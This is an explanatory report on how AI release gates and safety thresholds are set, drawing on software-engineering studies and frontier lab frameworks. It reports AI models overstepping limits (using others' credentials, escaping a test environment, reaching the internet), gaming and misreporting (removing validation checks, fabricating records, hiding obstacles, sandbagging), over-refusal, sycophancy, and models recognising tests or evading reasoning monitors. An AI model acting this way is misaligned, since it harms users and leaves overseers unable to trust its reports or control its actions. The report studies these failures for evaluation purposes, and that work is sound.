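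A test with an obvious purpose could produce the more familiar error, where the model works out what the testers want and does it. Training can make this harder to detect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. They measured scheming by counting "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Apollo Research reports that these actions became less common after the training, but explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. It says this awareness could explain part of the improvement. Likewise, if a team retrains a model after a failed test and the model then passes, it may have become safer or just better at recognising the test.

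Counts like these include only the suspicions that a model writes down. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In a safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that one of its newest models showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If a model's written reasoning reveals less, a low count of stated suspicions is weaker evidence that the test fooled it.

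Models also mistake ordinary use for tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study of nine models and 1,000 transcripts, in which every model labelled too many of the transcripts as tests. After release, a customer's ordinary request might therefore trigger the behaviour that a model normally shows only in tests.

### Estimating rare failures before release

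Basing tests on real use can make them more realistic. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses recent data from live products to predict how often a new model will misbehave, including in rare ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations.

The paper also checked the predictions against what happened after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than one of two simpler methods in 8 of 11 comparisons and more accurate than the other in all 4. The simpler methods relied on the previous model's record and on a set of challenging prompts. These results are encouraging, but they rest on few comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, the simulation would win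 at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time, and all 4 about 6% of the time.

Even with realistic conversations, a team would need about 300,000 without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in 100,000. The shop might not have that many conversations, and a business launching its first chatbot would have none. Outside evaluators have a similar problem because, as OpenAI points out, laboratories usually can't share private conversations with them. Old conversations also contain few examples of how people will use or attack a new feature.

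A team can find more failures with the same budget by looking where failures are most likely. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. For example, suppose the shop has a million conversations and a classifier marks 1% of them as suspicious. Reviewers check 1,000 suspicious conversations and find 50 leaks, then check 1,000 of the others and find none. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably have contained only one or two leaks, if any.

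To estimate the overall rate, the shop has to weight each group by its size. The suspicious group contributes 1% × 5%, or 0.05% of all conversations. The other group had no leaks, but by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, six times the suspicious group's contribution. The search worked well for finding leaks, but the shop still knows little about the ones its classifier doesn't recognise.

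OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing validation checks that were in their way, and fabricating records without telling the user. Because the auditing agents try to provoke failures, their success rate is a poor estimate of how often users would see a failure. Such results are therefore of little use in a gate based on failure rates, but a severity gate can block a release over a single confirmed case.

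## What happens when a gate blocks too much or too little?

Even a gate with well-chosen limits and thousands of test runs depends on how people respond to it. Developers who see too many false alarms may stop reading the findings or satisfy the gate by making the product less useful. A lenient gate can fail when somebody notices a problem but has no power to stop the release. Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary software. OpenAI has described one failure of a lenient gate in detail, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

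### Google's experience with false alarms

Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings after seeing too many of them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian et al., 2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs, a static-analysis tool, part of Google engineers' routine. In 2006, the company began running it every night and listing the results on a dashboard. Few engineers looked at it, partly because the dashboard was outside their normal work and mixed old warnings with new ones.

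Google then tried filing bug reports. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings, which led to 1,746 bug reports but only 640 fixes. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that many of the warnings were real but not important enough to fix.

In the third attempt, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments when a developer submitted code for review. Developers could suppress false warnings and filter the rest by the tool's confidence rating. Google dropped this approach in 2011, partly because developers had lost trust in the results and partly because developers with different settings saw different results from the same analysis.

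Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer sees it and takes no positive action. This includes warnings about real bugs that the developer didn't understand. By that definition, the false-alarm rate in the 2009 exercise was 84% if only a fix counts as positive action, or 56% if filing a bug report also counts.

Clearer wording in a check's message can reduce mistaken complaints without changing the threshold. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check on the use of a text-formatting function, where the function accepts only one kind of placeholder. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong, but it was right each time. The complaints stopped when the team added the placeholder rule to the message.

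Google found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it gave each check one of two roles. A check that stops the build must have no effective false positives, and the problems it reports should be easy to fix. A check that only comments during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues say they first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it matches the limit for similar systems elsewhere.

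Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment, and Google disables a check if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, a ratio of about 5% at most. This is encouraging, but the ratio doesn't account for reviewers who have stopped reading the comments, since they click neither button.

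Google therefore decides which checks may block mainly by their accuracy, and leaves some serious bugs out of the blocking checks because no tool can detect them reliably. This suits a company that can replace a faulty web service cheaply, but is less suitable for the shop's customer database because nobody can undo a theft. A delay costs the shop £2,000 and a theft £4,000,000, so blocking would be worthwhile even if only one block in 1,000 were justified.

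That calculation leaves out how the other 999 blocks would affect developers' attention. Suppose a gate finds 10 harmful flaws a year, and developers investigate every finding. A stricter threshold would find 12, but suppose the extra false alarms lead developers to dismiss 30% of findings without checking them. They would then fix only 8.4 harmful flaws a year on average. The stricter gate does worse if developers dismiss more than one finding in six.

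### What dependency alerts show about fatigue

Research on dependency bots gives some idea of how often developers dismiss alerts. A dependency is outside software that a program relies on. When a new version comes out, a bot opens a pull request, a proposed code change that developers can accept ("merge") or close.

In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 2,578 projects that used a bot called Greenkeeper with 1,273 that used no such tool. Developers merged only 32% of the bot's pull requests, but projects with the bot still upgraded 1.6 times as often. The bot may not explain the whole difference, since teams that install one may simply care more about updates. Even so, an alert system can be useful when people turn down most of its suggestions. The developers also had reason to be wary, since 24%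 of builds failed after a version change.

Developers responded more favourably to a newer bot, Dependabot. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found that developers in 1,823 projects merged 70% of 502,752 routine updates. The study included only projects that had already merged at least ten of the bot's pull requests, which probably raised that figure. *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues) did not set that condition, and found that developers in 978 JavaScript projects merged 57% of 4,195 security updates.

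Some teams still showed signs of fatigue. In He and colleagues' survey of 131 developers, about half had adjusted Dependabot to make it less noisy. Projects can limit how many of its pull requests are open at once, and 62.5% of the changes made to that limit more than 90 days after adoption lowered it. The bot had been dropped by 11.3% of projects. But only 31% of respondents agreed that it opened more pull requests than they could handle, while 47% disagreed. Fatigue seems to be a serious problem for some teams and a minor one for many others.

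Mohayeji and colleagues found that when developers didn't merge a bot's update for a flaw, they usually fixed it by hand, though this often took up to several months. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) reports that 41.7% of 1,677 fixes adopted in Java projects had no linked pull request or discussion. Counting only merged updates would miss these fixes.

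The same caution applies to code scanners. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, cites a study of 30 Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of security warnings. Some of those warnings may have been correct. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) classes every unaddressed warning as "non-actionable", including any that developers never saw. This classification is reasonable for studying alert fatigue, but it can't be used to measure a gate's false-alarm rate.

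Developers sometimes leave a real flaw unfixed because it can't affect their users. For *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2017), researchers told 64 projects about vulnerable dependencies. Sixteen replied, and 11 of those updated. Developers on two other projects said they used the vulnerable software only for testing. Another developer said that keeping up with all vulnerabilities would be "a full time job". A gate could avoid many false alarms by checking whether the released product contains the vulnerable code before applying the severity threshold.

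### When developers have to respond

Developers can ignore a dependency alert, but a gate forces them to fix the flaw, change its rating, request an exception or suppress the warning. *Quieting the Static* (2023) describes suppressions as settings or notes in the code that silence a tool or make it skip part of a program. According to *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), suppressions are common, and their causes include false positives, vague messages, code written by outsiders and developers' own decisions.

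Overrides are especially sensitive when the gate checks for secrets, such as passwords left in code. In an industrial case study, *Why secret detection tools are not enough: It's not just about false positives*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) note that developers can bypass the tools' warnings because the tools make mistakes. A bypass intended for false alarms also lets developers override a warning about a real password.

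This evidence supports the claim that developers get around warnings, but it doesn't show that they do so more often when a gate is stricter. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar teams with different thresholds, or one team before and after its threshold changes. A team can at least count how many blocks at each severity level end in a fix and how many end in an exception. If 45 of 50 medium findings end in exceptions, blocking releases over medium findings is creating paperwork and preventing very little.

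### Passing the gate by refusing

A team can also pass a strict safety gate by making its model refuse more requests. A chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that" passes any gate that counts only unsafe answers, such as leaked addresses or dangerous advice. Most cases are less extreme. Suppose the shop has three versions of its assistant, and its gate requires each to refuse at least 95% of attempts to get another customer's details.

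| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference | Gate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 2% | 88 points | Fail |
| Told to avoid talking about orders | 99% | 40% | 59 points | Pass |
| Checks who placed the order | 97% | 3% | 94 points | Pass |

The version told to avoid the subject has the best safety score of the three, but if customers ask 2,000 ordinary questions about their orders each day, it refuses 800 of them. The difference column shows this problem. It lists Youden's *J*, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a chatbot that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing.

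Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and models vary widely in how often they refuse. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a tightly controlled germ or toxin. Each model answered every request five times, and three other language models classified the replies. The share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

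Those rates include requests that a cautious developer might want a model to refuse. But a third of the requests were harmless, so a model that refused 94.6% of all requests must have refused at least 84% of the harmless ones, even if it refused all the others. For a biologist using an AI agent, one refusal can stop a whole series of steps.

Refusal rate alone was a poor measure of how well a model distinguished risky work from harmless work. Grok 4.20 distinguished them best, with a *J* of 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at spotting the riskiest requests. A gate that rewarded refusals would not have detected that decline.

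Weidener and colleagues, who work for a company that uses AI in science, don't attribute any of these refusals to release gates. They suggest that Anthropic's refusals came more from how the company provides access to its models than from the models themselves, since 99.8% of the refusals carried the same policy code. They also cite an earlier test of 32 models in which safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Strict gates could cause that pattern, but so could ordinary safety training without any gate.

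The remedy is to pair each harmful test request with a similar harmless one and set a limit for both. The shop could require the assistant to refuse at least 95% of attempts to get someone else's address and no more than 5% of requests from customers about their own. Maiorano's minimum for completed tasks might serve the same purpose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication.

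OpenAI had checked the update in several ways, but only some of the checks could block it.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Estimated how useful the model would be |
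| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaved in conversation | Informed the decision |
| A/B tests | How a small group of users liked the new version compared with the old | Informed the decision |

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company had no launch test for it.

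OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, largely because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was particularly poorly suited to finding this flaw. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also tracked these ratings, so it partly measured how well the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up. Adding more users would have made that measurement more precise without revealing the flaw.

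OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use had made clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes, arranged for independent verification or disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release.

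### Two failures in one release

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) writes that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule testers' vibe checks. The other half of the problem was that OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, so nobody knew how sycophantic the model was. The testers had only a vague concern, and they lacked the power to stop the release while somebody found out.

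Adding a sycophancy test or letting testers block the release might not have been enough on its own. If OpenAI had run a sycophancy test but used it only to track progress, as it mostly did with its deception tests, the update would have shipped with a bad score on record. If testers had been able to block the update but used that power to object to its tone, developers might have adjusted the tone and left the sycophancy in place.

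### Should an impression be able to block a release?

When a tester has only an impression that something is off, developers don't know what to fix or when they have fixed it. Other testers may not share the impression, and a manager who dislikes a launch for other reasons could use it as a pretext for blocking the launch. False alarms could also be common, because people who know the old version well may find any change a little strange, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

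Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 8 of those and to 27 of the 90 harmless ones. If every objection blocked a release, 27 of the 35 blocks, or 77%, would be false alarms. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had misgivings about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell whether the real rate is higher or lower. The GPT-4o case alone isn't enough to estimate it, because people remember the objection that proved right.

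The best reply is that an objection could start an investigation without cancelling the release. With the same numbers, a company would hold 35 updates to catch 8 harmful ones, or about 4.4 holds for each harmful update caught. If each hold lasted two days, catching one would take almost nine days of delay in total. That seems worthwhile for a personality change in a product that, by OpenAI's estimate, 500 million people used each week, but less so for an urgent security fix.

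A two-day investigation could also replace the impression with better evidence. Testers could compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and write down the behaviour that bothered them. If they couldn't tell the versions apart, the company could release the update. If they kept picking out the new version because it praised bad ideas, developers could start building a sycophancy test from those answers.

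Subjectivity is a weak reason to exclude these signals altogether, because severity ratings are subjective too, as Wunder and colleagues' repeat survey showed. A rating of "high" may also depend on who gave it and when, even though it looks firmer than "it feels off".

### Holds, expiring exceptions and trial periods

Holds for human review, exceptions that expire and warning-only periods for new tests all make a gate more flexible, but they suit different problems.

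| Remedy | Best suited to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for human review | A finding that may or may not be real or serious | Reviewers fall behind and approve without looking |
| Exception that expires | A real finding that the team has decided to accept for now | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Warning-only period | A new test with an unknown false-alarm rate | The test never gains the power to block |

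A hold would have suited the GPT-4o update best, because the testers had a concern but no clear finding. However, reviewers only have time for so many holds. If a gate holds ten findings a week and reviewers can examine six, the backlog grows to 32 in eight weeks, and someone will be tempted to approve them all at once. The team should send fewer findings to review or hire more reviewers, and decide in advance what happens if nobody reviews a finding in time. If that finding is a possible leak of customer data, the release should stay blocked.

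An expiring exception is more useful when everyone agrees about the facts, as with the leak in the shop's switched-off gift-tracking feature. That exception should end when somebody switches the feature back on, even if that happens the next day. A date is a useful backup when no such event exists. The case for expiry dates rests on the reasoning that an exception with no end can outlast the reason for it, but neither Google's account nor the studies of dependency bots tests whether expiry dates reduce harm.

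A warning-only period lets a team measure a new test's false-alarm rate before the test can delay a release. By the rule of three, if reviewers check 30 independent findings and all are justified, the false-alarm rate is probably below 10%. Developers may ignore warnings, as Google's did with compiler warnings, so the team should assign someone to check the findings and set a date for deciding whether the test may block. Zeloni and colleagues' gate puts new judge models through a similar trial.

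Google also avoids a rush of old problems when it introduces a blocking check. Its engineers run the new check across all existing code, propose fixes, and turn on the block only after the old cases are gone. In a survey of developers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to get them and 2% responded negatively. An AI team could run a new safety test on the live version of its product, deal with the failures it finds, and then let the test block new releases. But if the test finds a flaw that could seriously hurt someone, the team should block releases with that flaw immediately, even if the test isn't yet set to block releases.

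## What blocks a release at the frontier laboratories?

Frontier laboratories mostly decide whether to release a model by asking whether it has dangerous abilities and, if so, whether the safeguards around it are good enough. They don't usually compare each finding with a severity threshold. They also judge separately how the model behaved in tests. That judgement resembles the shop's release gate, but in the best-documented recent case, OpenAI published no pass mark for it.

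Capability thresholds are common but not universal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined 12 companies' safety policies. Nine policies had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

### What OpenAI's levels measure

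OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The shop's leaked address falls far short of that, as do most findings from ordinary safety tests. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and defines a High and a Critical level for each.

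| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
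| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown for example by sustained progress at five times the 2024 speed |

For a Critical model in any of these areas, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

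OpenAI runs automated tests on a model before launch. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. A high score isn't conclusive. The company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, and then makes a judgement based on all the available evidence.

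A chatbot that refuses to help with an attack passes the shop's safety test, but in these capability tests a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because an attacker may later find a better way to use the model.

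Capability tests can also be misleading if a model deliberately does badly, which is known as sandbagging. The blogger thezvi suspects this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Its scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The two sets of tests may instead have measured different skills. The framework's response to sandbagging is to find a test method that overcomes it, or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

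### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. The leadership can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

An adviser who thinks a model is unsafe therefore can't block it, but the board of directors can by reversing a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also demand reports. To step in, the board has to learn of the problem in time and be willing to overrule the chief executive. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it somewhat harder for leaders to ignore a warning quietly.

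OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 and had paused much of the work connected with GPT-6 Astra until that work could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. This was the first Critical rating it had given. The April 2025 version of the framework is still the latest found for this report.

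OpenAI paused work and promised stronger safeguards, so it did not simply ignore the rule. But the 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only at the High level, so it gave outsiders no Critical standard for checking Astra's protections.

### Reviews between research, internal use and release

A model can do harm before it reaches customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI describes three stages in a model's lifecycle and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

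The table is based on a Japanese news summary of that post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "Alignment" here means the model behaves as its developers intend.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | What OpenAI checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in environments cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the isolation holds when its strongest models try to escape |
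| Internal deployment | Employees use it in real work | Alignment, filters against misuse, monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how it behaves in replays of past coding work, and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, filters against misuse, investigation of suspicious users | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from internal use, and outside testing for the most capable models |

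The review before internal use is arguably as important as the one before public release, because internal use gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages and source code. A badly behaved model could damage the systems that OpenAI uses to build and monitor other models. Internal use can also reveal failures that tests miss, as it did with the long-running model described earlier.

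OpenAI has also started to put a gate inside the research stage. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI says it aspires for these documents to become "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but it is still working on the framework.

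Blocking a release comes too late to prevent some harms, as an incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows. An agent in a training task found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the task until 2.5 hours after that. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

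OpenAI now has a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This helps if the delay comes from shutting down software, but makes almost no difference if people spend two hours deciding whether to give the instruction. In that case, OpenAI would do better to agree in advance which alerts trigger an automatic stop. Its systems now stop the work automatically if they detect that a research model has reached the internet.

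### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two areas. It did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and its permissions, and it fell short in how it reported its work to users.

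OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's behaviour, not to a capability threshold, though the model's abilities may have made the shortcomings more dangerous. OpenAI had already tested the previous model for such behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, covers tests of whether the model respects warnings, exploits a planted opportunity to cheat, or deceives users about coding work or a broken search tool.

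Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which Jain meant giving up when a task becomes difficult. For example, if an agent needs a folder that it has no permission to open, a lazy one stops, while an overeager one might use somebody else's password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

| Version of the agent | Gives up | Breaks the restriction | Tasks abandoned per day | Breaches per day |
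|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 1% | 150 | 5 |
| Persistent | 10% | 4% | 50 | 20 |

The persistent version abandons fewer tasks, but only about seven fewer for each extra breach. By the expected-cost rule, it is better only if a breach does less harm than seven abandoned tasks, which is hard to believe when the breach is a stolen password. A third version that asks for permission and continues with the rest of the task while it waits might reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

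A false account of the work makes a breach worse. If an agent admits that it used a colleague's password, the company can change the password and check what the agent opened, but it won't know to do either if the agent reports only that the task is complete.

Jain gave no score for either area and no minimum that the model had to reach. OpenAI calls its bar "extremely high", but outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it, or whether the company set the bar before it saw the results.

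Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but not the process. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, wanted enforceable, government-led rules.

Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to that of a carmaker that knows a vehicle's brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports withholding the model, but a carmaker can measure stopping distance against a public standard, and no such standard exists for an agent that exceeds its permissions. Baronchelli conceded that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

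The lack of a number matters more because OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with what sounds like one of the two faults that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In its safety report, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work.

OpenAI may have had good reasons. The omissions may have been less common or less serious than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or the model may have been much better at staying within scope. Or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. If it had published a limit and both models' scores, outsiders could have told these explanations apart.

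### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

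Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore count as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This could happen if the model can automate attacks but its release would add little harm because attackers already have tools that work nearly as well. OpenAI doesn't have to decide how much harm a release would add before it gives the rating, though it may consider other companies' models when it decides which safeguards are sufficient.

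According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned serious cyber risks but left the threshold for later, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but Anterola and colleagues say it has not committed to particular safeguards if a test produces a particular result. The company therefore has more freedom than OpenAI to decide what a worrying result requires. Anthropic can still slow down without such a commitment, and it recently delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks.

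xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 was unusual in giving numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that puts pressure on models to contradict what they believe. xAI may have changed these limits since then.

The limit on restricted requests, one in 20, resembles the failure-rate rules that application teams use. It is much stricter than the dishonesty limit of one in two, but an attacker who can try 60 independent wordings would still have about a 95% chance of success against a model that answers one in 20. The dishonesty limit is lenient by ordinary standards, because a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

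Anterola and colleagues propose translating the companies' different thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without the AI model.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs £1 million, for a total of £20 million. If a model's release raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to £45 million, so the model adds £25 million. If releasing it only to vetted customers cut the added harm by 90%, the model would add £2.5 million. Its capability rating would be the same in both cases despite the tenfold difference in harm, which is a good reason to judge a model together with its safeguards and the people who can use it.

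Many attacks also require several steps, and the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five steps works half the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If an AI model raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the whole attack works about 8% of the time, roughly two and a half times as often. A laboratory that tested each step separately might underestimate the combined effect of five modest improvements.

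The method makes assumptions visible, but they may still be wrong. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative, and the evidence on how much restricting access reduces harm is among the weakest parts of their model. For biological risks, they found the evidence too thin to justify any numerical limit.

### What the EU code asks for

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set a numerical limit. The signatory also has to allow a safety margin, because its tests may understate the danger or its safeguards may work less well than expected. It should release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

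OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), describes how the company meets the code and a similar law in California. It says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach. For cybersecurity and biology, the top two of its three tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model without further protections if the remaining risk is too great. When it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

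The two documents define severe harm differently. The governance framework uses the legal definition, which covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The older Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 200 people would meet only the legal definition. A company that tested only for the larger disasters could therefore miss risks it is legally required to manage.

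As a safety margin, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is sensible, but how much evidence is enough to rule it out is still a judgement. To illustrate a numerical margin, suppose a score of 60% on a test of 200 independent tasks marks the start of a higher tier, and a model scores 55%. The 95% range around that score runs from about 48% to 62%, so a laboratory that uses the upper end would treat the model as having reached the tier. This margin covers only chance variation, so if better supporting software would raise the model's score to 70%, the laboratory needs a larger margin or a better test.

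The published tiers contain no such scores. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable but describes them in phrases such as "substantial capability uplift", which two evaluators could interpret differently. Most of its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, and it has not yet set out any for harmful manipulation. The company also writes its own acceptance criteria, so signing the code doesn't by itself stop it from choosing lenient ones.

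### Should laboratories fix their limits in advance?

Discretion lets a laboratory respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so no numerical limit could have blocked the update for that fault. Discretion also lets people discount a score when they have reason to think the model recognised the test. Laboratories have had few major launches, so they have little past data for choosing a numerical limit.

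Developers can also treat a published threshold as a target. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. If OpenAI announced that an agent must respect 99% of warnings in a particular test, developers could train the agent on similar warnings until it passed, and it might still ignore an unfamiliar one. The company could reduce this risk by publishing the threshold and keeping the test cases secret.

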